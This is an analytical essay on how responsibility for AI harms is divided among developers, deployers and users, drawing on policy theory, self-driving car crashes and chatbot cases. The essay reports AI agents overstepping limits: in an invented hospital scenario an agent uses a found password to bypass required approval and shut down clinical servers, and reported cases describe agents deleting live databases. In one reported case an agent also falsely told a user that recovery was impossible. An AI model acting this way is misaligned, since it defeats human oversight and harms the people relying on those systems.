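# Whether blame for an AI disaster falls on frontier model capability or on deployers and users

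## How the explanation of a disaster decides what gets regulated

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does serious harm, several parties have usually contributed. One company trained the model, another company (or the same one) built it into a product, and somebody gave it instructions. People arguing about blame tend to single out one of these. Lawmakers who blame what the model was able and inclined to do have a reason to restrict the training of more capable models, while those who blame the product or the user have a reason to regulate businesses or control access, and can leave training alone. The cases so far range from car crashes to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Political scientists have studied for decades how explanations turn into rules after oil spills, nuclear accidents and school shootings.

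### One shutdown, three explanations

In an invented case, a group of eight hospitals uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions in software over many steps with little supervision, to maintain its computer network. The agent installs updates, restarts servers and handles security alerts. One night it shuts down the servers that hold patient records and medication orders. Staff switch to paper, ambulances go to other towns, and two patients die before the network is back.

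Suppose investigators find that a thief bought a technician's password, logged in, and told the agent to take everything offline ahead of a ransom demand. This is misuse, meaning harm that a user intends and uses the system to cause. The obvious remedy is an access rule, which governs who may use a model. It could require identity checks on customers or limit the most capable models to vetted organisations.

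Now suppose there was no thief. The firm that sold the product had given the agent administrator rights over the entire network and did not require a person to approve shutdowns. A technician asked the agent to isolate one infected machine, and it cut off everything connected to that machine, including clinical servers. Legislators would then favor a deployment rule, which governs how companies may build a model into products and sell them. They might require human approval for drastic actions, or a trial period before any sale to a hospital.

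Or suppose the technician was honest and the product carefully designed. The agent was told to clear all security alerts by morning and never to touch a clinical server without approval. It found a password in an old script, used it to bypass the approval step, and switched off the servers that were producing the alerts. Checks on users would not have prevented this, and a better-designed product might have stopped the agent only until it found another way around. Attention then shifts to the model itself, and the remedy becomes a training rule, which governs whether or how companies may train, test and internally use more capable models.

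That night, nobody in the hospital could tell these versions apart. A real investigation might well find some of each: a thief, excessive permissions and an agent that did more than the thief had asked.

### Who controls what

The company that trains a model is its developer (European Union law calls it the provider). The developer chooses the data, the amount of computing power and the behaviour to reward, which together determine most of what the model can do. It also runs most of the testing, sometimes with outside evaluators, and can use the model internally before the public knows about it. The developer also decides how to release the model. If it sells access through its own servers, it can monitor the traffic and cut off a customer. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone with the hardware can run a copy and the developer can no longer withdraw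 it.

The deployer, the organisation that uses a model in a product or service, controls integration. It writes the standing instructions, connects the model to tools and accounts, and sets its permissions. Developers are often deployers too. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. The hospital case arguably has two deployers, since the hospital group could have refused to grant administrator rights. The user controls little besides the instructions.

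A model's capability is what it can do when its safeguards do not stop it, and its inclination is what it tends to do without being asked. A model that could take over a network but never does so unprompted has the capability without the inclination. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and permissions meant to keep a capability from doing harm, and both developer and deployer supply them. The categories overlap a little, because training a model to refuse certain requests is a safeguard that works by changing its inclinations. The thief got past the safeguards and used the model's capability, so inclination played little part. The badly built product lacked a safeguard. Inclination caused most of the damage only in the case where the agent circumvented its instructions.

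Every version of the story, however, depends on the model's capability, because a model too weak to run a network could not have shut one down, whoever was using it. So a person who wants to slow the training of frontier models, the general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, can truthfully cite any version. An opponent can also truthfully reply that the hospitals' decision to connect their servers to one another was equally necessary to the disaster.

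### Cause, liability and prevention

People use "blame" for three questions that can have different answers: what caused a harm, who has to pay for it, and whom the state should regulate to prevent a repeat.

The usual test of cause, whether the harm would have happened but for the thing in question, identifies too many causes. The patients would have lived if there had been no thief, but also if no one had granted the administrator rights, if the model had been less skilled with networks, or if the purchasing committee had chosen a night shift over an agent.

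Courts start from that test but also require the defendant's conduct to be the proximate cause, meaning roughly that the harm was a foreseeable and fairly direct result of it. A stranger's crime often breaks the link, though usually not when a careful company would have guarded against that crime, as a lock maker would against burglary. Under negligence, the most common standard, victims must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The families would have a decent claim against the software firm over those administrator rights. Against the developer, they would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently in training, which is hard while methods for controlling what models are inclined to do remain unreliable. Under strict liability they would not have to show this, because the defendant pays whether or not it took reasonable care. American courts apply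 strict liability to blasting with explosives, for example, and to products with manufacturing defects.

Regulators can put a duty on a party that did nothing wrong. Since the 1970s, American drug makers have had to sell many medicines in child-resistant packaging. Nobody blames the drug maker when a parent leaves a bottle open, but the maker is well placed to prevent the next poisoning. Similarly, a legislature could hold the thief responsible for the hospital deaths, let a court order the software firm to pay damages, and still put the new rule on the developer, if one change to one model would protect every hospital. Or it could require hospitals to keep a backup system that no agent can reach, which would be much cheaper than a limit on training and would have reduced the harm in every version above.

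### Causal stories

In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that when the facts support many possible causes, politics determines which one is accepted. A causal story is an account of a harm that identifies its cause, and therefore who should pay or change. People put up with droughts and blizzards because they see them as nobody's doing. A bad condition becomes a matter for government once enough people come to believe that human action caused it.

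Stone sorted the stories into four types by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result. Most of the everyday examples below come from *Developing Causal Stories*, a section of an open textbook on public administration.

| Type | Action and result | Everyday example | The hospital shutdown, told this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody guided the action or intended the result | Hurricanes, floods, some illness | The software failed in a way nobody could have foreseen |
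| Mechanical | People intended the result, and something or someone without discretion carried it out | Officials who apply a policy to the letter | The agent did what its makers had trained it to do: clear alerts |
| Intentional | Someone acted on purpose and knew the harm would follow | Companies that sold cigarettes after seeing evidence of the danger | A thief used the agent to hold hospitals to ransom |
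| Inadvertent | Someone acted on purpose and did not want the result | A US school law of 2001 meant to close achievement gaps, after which schools taught to the test | The software firm handed over administrator rights to save time |

Much of the politics is about moving a harm from one row to another. People accused of intent say they were at worst careless, and people accused of carelessness say it was an accident. Victims and their advocates push the other way, and proof that somebody knew about the harm helps them most. Such proof put the cigarette makers in the intentional row. Two parts of the same event can also be explained differently. In 2018 Hawaii sent its residents a false warning of an incoming missile. Human error caused the alert, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system.

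Prior knowledge could matter in the same way for AI. Developers publish reports on how their models behaved in tests before release. If such a report described an agent bypassing an approval step, the developer would struggle to claim after the hospital deaths that nobody could have foreseen this behaviour.

An agent that acts against its instructions fits the scheme badly. Stone's mechanical type covers things "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences", and this agent was trained but produced consequences that no one intended. The 1989 article classed machines that run amok as accidents, along with the weather. An accident calls for sympathy and perhaps some relief money. To get a rule on training, somebody has to persuade lawmakers that the developer was careless to train the model in that way, or to train one so capable at all, which turns the story into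 an inadvertent one. So the fight over a disobedient agent would probably be over whether the harm was an accident or the result of carelessness, and would not involve the thief.

Besides assigning blame, a winning story identifies the victims, gives certain people standing as the "fixers", and creates new political alliances, according to the summary of Stone's later book *Policy Paradox* in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement, 2015). In the case of the hospitals, the fixers would be security firms and the police if people blamed the thief, auditors and health regulators if they blamed the badly built product, and researchers who study how to control models if they blamed the disobedient agent. Each group has a professional interest in its version, whether or not that version is right.

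Stone argued that causal theories in politics are neither right nor wrong, and that disputes over them "are fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". This seems overstated for an incident that leaves server logs. If the logs show no intruder, they rule out theft as the explanation. But they cannot settle which of the remaining true causes ought to count, and Stone's description fits that dispute well.

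### Disasters and the proposals that wait for them

A disaster creates an audience for explanations of its cause. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, based on interviews with people in American health and transport policy, describes policy-making as three separate streams: problems, proposals, and politics, which includes elections and public opinion. Change becomes likely when the streams come together during a short "window". In Kingdon's model, proposals often exist before the problem that helps them become law, and their backers wait for a problem to attach them to.

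Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a sudden shock that can open a policy window. The term was loose and included, for example, policymakers' personal experiences. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed it so that he could test it on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

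The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 is the plainest example of a disaster advancing proposals that already existed. The hijackers had carried sprays and box cutters through airport checkpoints and then got through cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress addressed both weaknesses, but its most immediate product was the USA Patriot Act, a set of criminal-justice and intelligence measures. Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that the political right had wanted many of these measures, perhaps most, for years. Congress passed the act before the official inquiry into the attacks existed.

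Much of the aviation law that followed also drew on existing ideas. According to Warnement, the Lockerbie bombing and the loss of TWA flight 800 in 1996 had already prompted discussion of them. Investigators attributed the loss of flight 800 to exploding fuel vapour, not a bomb, but it had looked enough like Lockerbie to keep security proposals advancing. A wrong explanation of a disaster can therefore still produce proposals that lawmakers use later.

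Part of the 2019 paper retracts Birkland's earlier assumption that a disaster narrows debate to a few causal stories and so simplifies the choice of remedy. After September 11, the range of proposals grew to include bomb detectors and checks on airport employees, neither of which had much to do with how the hijackers got in.

Oil and nuclear power show how the same kind of shock can produce different politics. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and television showed oiled birds and seals in what viewers considered pristine wilderness. Environmental groups testified to congressional committees more readily than before and named particular spills. Oil companies testified less than before, and when they did, they discussed spills in general. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. The nuclear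 industry was far readier to testify than the oil companies were. It argued that the accident was a success because "defence in depth", meaning layers of backup systems, had worked. According to Birkland, the politics differed because nuclear policy was already polarised, with a federal government that had turned from promoter to sceptic, and because the harm from Three Mile Island was uncertain enough for the industry to interpret it in its own favour.

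People would probably disagree about an AI incident that security staff catch in time, as they did about Three Mile Island. Critics would call it a near-disaster, and the developer would call it proof that its safeguards work. The developer would find it much harder to present the deaths of two identifiable patients as a success.

Three Mile Island at most sped up the decline of nuclear power in the United States, although it also has a reputation for having stopped the building of plants there. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, on whose history of the industry Birkland relies, found that the closed circle of officials and legislators who had promoted nuclear power had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident, and that the civilian nuclear option was for practical purposes dead by then. This is a reason to doubt that a single AI disaster would halt the training of stronger models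 while the money and the politics still favour it.

### Columbine

On April 20, 1999, two students at Columbine High School in Colorado killed twelve students and a teacher, and then themselves. The case suits a test of these ideas because people could blame the weapons, the sellers, the killers or the culture around them, and they blamed all of these. Politicians and journalists pointed to the easy supply of guns, to violent music and video games, to lax parents, to communities that had lost touch with their young, and to a shortage of money for preventing violence in schools. (Public opinion was movable as well, up to a point: Haider-Markel and Joslyn (2001), in *Gun Policy, Opinion, Tragedy, and Blame Attribution*, found that the framing of the issue shifted whom people blamed.)

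*Guns, Hollywood, and School Safety* (Lawrence and Birkland, 2004) compares the content of news coverage and legislative activity in Congress after the Columbine shooting. The two converged on gun control but otherwise differed substantially over what kind of problem Columbine was and what to do about it. The gap widened when prominent politicians steered reporters towards story lines that had little to do with the bills moving through Congress.

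Fifteen years later Birkland described the research rather differently, writing that the stories in the press and in the Congressional Record had not varied greatly. The two accounts may describe different things, since members of Congress can repeat in speeches much of what the newspapers say and then legislate on something else. In both accounts, the law was narrower than the public discussion. Congress increased penalties for school shooters and funding for school security.

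The gun explanation for the Columbine shooting is the hardest part of the test, because it identified a specific gap in the law that Congress still did not close. *Laws That Bit The Bullet* (Schildkraut and Hernandez, 2013) traces how the killers got their weapons. An eighteen-year-old friend bought them two shotguns and a rifle at a gun show, from private sellers who did not have to run background checks. One of the killers had written about that gap in a class paper. Members of Congress had been introducing bills to regulate gun shows since May 1998, eleven months before the shooting, and within three weeks of it they had put a new one before both chambers. None of the bills passed, even though the cause was well documented and the shooting was the most heavily covered act of school violence in the country's history.

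Birkland explains the outcome by what Congress was able and willing to do. The First Amendment restricts laws against violent entertainment. The federal government can fund schools but does not run them. The National Rifle Association, the main gun-owners' lobby, had enough influence in Congress to block gun control. That left penalties and grants. The same two researchers returned to the case in *Media framing and policy change after Columbine* (2009) and concluded that the shooting had a limited effect on policy and mostly sped up the adoption of measures already available to schools.

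Arkansas responded in the same way, on a smaller scale. After two boys aged eleven and thirteen shot dead five people at a school in Jonesboro in March 1998, the state changed its law on the people who use the guns. From 1999, prosecutors could charge a child of any age with capital or first-degree murder. If lawmakers treated the hospital shutdown similarly, even a widely accepted explanation that blamed reckless training could lead to longer sentences for hackers and a grant programme for hospital security, because legislatures already have those tools and know how to use them.

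### What the theory cannot predict

None of this provides a way to forecast. Birkland calls events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know how much an event focused attention until its effects appear, and he has allowed about two years for that. His early models measured how much attention an event drew but left out what people said about its causes. He also concedes that researchers tend to study fields prone to disasters, which may mean they are selecting cases by outcome.

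The size of a shock also doesn't determine the direction of the response. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident reopened the debate on nuclear power in Europe and the United States, and countries drew different conclusions from it. Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* (2019) reports a study by Brian Schaffner and David Barney which found that American opinion became more polarised after each mass shooting, with no net movement towards or away from stricter gun laws. Agreement on the cause might even make a law harder to pass. Birkland suggests that compromise needs some vagueness, and that a clear diagnosis can make the side with something to lose more resistant.

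Birkland is more confident about the sequence of debate after a disaster. Explanations and remedies multiply in the first days, then narrow as people learn which ideas are unconstitutional, unaffordable or short of votes. Advocates of change have to move quickly and put forward as many proposals as they can. Defenders of the existing rules can object to haste, or to exploiting a tragedy, and wait for attention to fade. Frequent disasters may also help the defenders, since Birkland thinks that disasters may stop working as focusing events if they become frequent enough.

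## Car crashes, from driver error to self-driving software

Cars offer a long record of people shifting blame between a machine and its user. For the first half of the twentieth century, most Americans blamed drivers for crashes. Police looked for the traffic violation behind each crash, carmakers and safety councils ran campaigns urging people to drive carefully, and safety experts joked about "the nut behind the wheel". The remedies were also aimed at drivers, and included licences, lessons, speed limits and fines. Blaming drivers was largely right, in that most crashes would not have happened if some driver had behaved better, but it didn't explain why some people survived crashes that killed others.

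Hugh DeHaven survived a mid-air collision as a trainee pilot in the First World War, and blamed his internal injuries on the buckle of his safety belt. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, and concluded that the body can survive great force if the force is spread out. He and colleagues at Cornell University applied the idea to aircraft and then to cars. A car crash includes a second collision, between the occupants and the inside of the car. In the cars of the 1950s, rigid steering columns, hard dashboards and doors that flew open made this second collision more dangerous, and engineers could change all of them without changing how people drove.

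In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader brought this research to the public and accused carmakers of knowingly selling dangerous designs. In Stone's terms, he was moving road deaths from the accidental category towards the intentional one. In the first chapter, Nader argued that the Chevrolet Corvair's rear suspension could make drivers lose control in a turn, though a federal study in 1972 found that the car handled no worse than comparable cars of its time. General Motors, the Corvair's maker, hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Congress passed a safety law within six months. Nearly 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, but it was this scandal, rather than any particular crash, that drew attention to those deaths.

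The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the federal government to set minimum performance standards for new vehicles. The standards had to protect the public from "unreasonable risk of accidents" caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and from unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents did happen. The second requirement put DeHaven's idea into law. The first standards applied to cars built from 1968 and covered features such as seat belts and steering columns that give way in a crash. The Act also required carmakers to tell owners about safety defects.

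This was a deployment rule, because it applied to the cars a company sold and left the company free to design and test what it liked beforehand. Carmakers certify their own compliance, so they can sell a new model without waiting for government approval. A companion law passed at the same time addressed drivers too, by pushing the states to improve driver education and licensing.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

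On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its timeline of the crash covers about six seconds.

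| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classified her as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
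| 1.5 | Switched to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Switched to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and held off braking | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

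Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, and by then hard braking could not. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

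Vasquez's account with a video service was streaming a television show for the whole drive. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her lawyers later argued, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another. In a re-enactment at night, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague at the edge of the roadway when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

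The investigators also criticized the company. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at video of Vasquez before the crash.

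The NTSB described the driver's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. But it still named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's failings, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. This ranking has no legal force, because the NTSB does not assign fault and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

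The local prosecutors, in Maricopa County, passed the decision on whether to charge Uber to Yavapai County because they had worked with the company on a public safety campaign (Jones Day, 2019). The Yavapai County attorney wrote in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). The letter gave no reasons, so nobody outside the prosecutor's office knows exactly why the company wasn't charged. One obstacle may have been that Uber's failings were spread across many decisions and employees, while Vasquez's were on video. Polk did ask for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

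In September 2020 Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had removed the second employee from the car. The prosecutor said that she "had one job and one job only". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they only partly control.

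*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in an Arizona State University law journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Herzberg was in plain view for over five seconds, so Vasquez did not have to respond instantly. The stronger complaint is that Uber gave one person a job that people predictably fail at and hardly checked whether she was doing it.

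The criminal penalty therefore fell on the driver alone. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor also suspended Uber's permission to test in the state. Uber had already stopped testing everywhere, and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It rewrote the software without any regulator ordering it to. The new version kept an object's history when reclassifying it, allowed for people crossing mid-block, and no longer delayed braking. Uber also kept the Volvo system switched on. When Uber simulated the crash with the revised software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and missed Herzberg.

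No federal standard required any of this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets standards under the 1966 law, still had none for automated driving more than fifty years after the law passed. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make developers submit safety reports before testing, and that Arizona review applications before granting permits, but it has no power to enforce its recommendations.

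When a state suspends a company's road-testing permit, it also slows development, because companies improve driving software partly by running it on public roads. NHPR reports that the death forced other companies to slow down as well.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran taxis with nobody at the wheel, so it had no safety driver like Vasquez. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to move out of traffic after one.

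The first driver had at least as much to do with the woman's injuries as Cruise did, but the suspension order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023) mentions only an "unknown third-party vehicle". The department could not act against an unknown driver, but it could suspend Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, which it did on October 24. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

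The grounds for suspension were split evenly between the vehicles' safety and Cruise's candour. According to the order, the video that Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. But it harshly criticised Cruise for poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators (Fortune, 2024).

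Federal prosecutors charged Cruise over a false written report to NHTSA. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says the report left out the dragging, although Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day. In November 2024 the company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and accept three years of conditions in return for a deferred prosecution. It is hard to say whether Cruise would have lost its permits for so long over the dragging alone.

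The remedy covered both the permit and the software. Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 driverless systems and replaced it with a version that, it said, would have kept the car still. Cruise owned all the cars, so it had no customers to notify. The business did not recover. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). When GM (2024) stopped funding the taxis that December, it cited the time and money needed and the growing competition, and did not mention the crash. Cruise had lost ground for fourteen months by then, which presumably made the competition a bigger concern.

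### Tesla in Florida, 2019 to 2026

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

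Tesla argued that McGee was to blame, and pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it was not designed for. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total, far more than McGee, despite its smaller share of the responsibility.

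Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the main business lobby, objects to a duty to fit cars with features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cap the punitive award at three times the compensation, which would be roughly $128 million based on Tesla's share. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

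The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the award has no basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That finding does not rule out punitive damages, which depend on how badly a defendant behaved. A company can behave very badly while causing only a third of a harm. The group's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is the relevant one.

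The verdict ordered Tesla to pay damages but did not restrict its permission to sell cars or require it to change its software, though a large enough award may persuade a company to change its product voluntarily. Tesla did change the software after an NHTSA investigation. In December 2023, it recalled about two million cars and sent them an update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. In a California case, prosecutors blamed the driver, bringing vehicular manslaughter charges after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in December 2019 and killed two people.

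### One use and one driver

Regulators can judge a car by how it behaves on the road because people buy cars to drive them. They can require a steering column to give way under a certain force because every driver sits behind one. But people use a general-purpose model to write software, run a hospital's network or talk about an illness, and regulators can learn little about its behaviour in one of these uses from a test designed for another. Uber could replay the Tempe crash and show that its new software would have braked, but a developer that corrects an agent's behaviour in a hospital has much weaker grounds for expecting the correction to work in a bank.

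The parties to a car crash are also easier to identify. Uber wrote the driving software, installed it and employed the person at the wheel. The Florida jury had to divide responsibility between one company and one identified driver. After the hospital shutdown, a jury might have to divide it among a developer, the firm that built the product, the hospital group, a technician and a thief in another country. Licences and car registrations help identify drivers, but the user of a model may be an anonymous account or another program.

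The analogy between self-driving cars and general-purpose models is weakest on permits. Uber and Cruise needed public streets to develop their software, and a state could bar them from those streets within days or weeks. Developers of general-purpose models do most of their work in data centres, usually without a comparable permit that an official could suspend.

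## Chatbots that gave wrong answers and agents that deleted data

In most early failures of language models in ordinary business, people lost money or data but nobody was injured. The victims complained to the company whose website or product they were using, and that company usually paid them or repaired the damage. The developer of the underlying model was hardly involved, even when the model had acted against its instructions.

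### An airline, a clinic and a city

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not allow this, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within a week, and was still pursuing it the following February, when an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

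Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summed this up as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Retellings often attribute that wording to the airline itself. Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

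Rivers decided the rest of the case under ordinary negligence law. Air Canada had a duty to take reasonable care that its statements to customers were accurate, and it had failed to do so. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website over another or check the two against each other. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference between the fares, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

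The decision is a weak precedent because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the airline was represented by an employee and never filed the contract terms it relied on. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it ran, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under Rivers's reasoning, it did not matter whether the chatbot used AI or who had built it, so nobody had to consider the responsibility of the airline's suppliers.

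A more senior court has since taken the same approach in Germany. Aesthetify, a company that sells Botox and laser treatments, had a website chatbot that described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither doctor held that title, according to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026). A consumer association sued to make the company stop, and on May 12, 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party and treated its answers as the company's own conduct, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). German law allows an order of this kind without proof of carelessness, so a deployer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could still lose. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice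 (CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026)).

In New York the deployer was the city government. In October 2023 Mayor Eric Adams announced a chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 reporters found it telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and landlords they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in New York. Fortune (2024) reported that Adams conceded the errors and kept the chatbot online. The city also strengthened its warning, advising users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice, according to The City (2024).

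Under that warning, users had to do the checking that Rivers had said Air Canada's customers need not do. They also bore the risk, since a restaurant that kept its waiters' tips on the chatbot's advice would probably still have owed the waiters that money. Los Angeles had a safer approach. Its chief information officer told reporters that the city closely curated its chatbots' content and did not use large language models for them.

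Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would shut the chatbot down. He called it "functionally unusable", put its cost at about half a million dollars and blamed the previous administration, according to Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot that was caught telling businesses* (2026). The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s* MyCity system, the $100 million project that included the chatbot, found that the city had managed the project and its contracts poorly. This was ordinary political blame, directed at the previous mayor and a city agency. Mamdani's complaint was about how Adams had spent public money and had little to do with Microsoft's technology.

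### Agents with access to live data

A chatbot's wrong answer causes harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent connected to live systems can cause harm directly. In three well-documented cases, an agent deleted, or reportedly deleted, something people were using.

| Case | What the agent did | What it had access to | Who blamed whom | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, then said that recovery was impossible | The customer's only database, which served both testing and live use | The customer mainly blamed Replit, whose chief executive accepted the blame | Replit separated test data from live data, improved its restore function and promised a planning-only mode |
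| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Reportedly chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on | Whatever the engineer using it could reach, which was more than Amazon expected | Some employees blamed AI tools that Amazon had not supervised, and Amazon blamed user error | Amazon made a colleague's review mandatory for access to live systems |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Found a stored credential and used it to delete a live database and its backups | PocketOS's entire account at its hosting company, Railway | PocketOS's founder blamed Cursor and Railway, and Railway blamed its own defaults and the way agents behave | Railway made such deletions reversible for 48 hours |

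Replit sells a service that writes software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent nine days building an application with it. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. Lemkin recovered the data with a restore function that the agent had said would not work.

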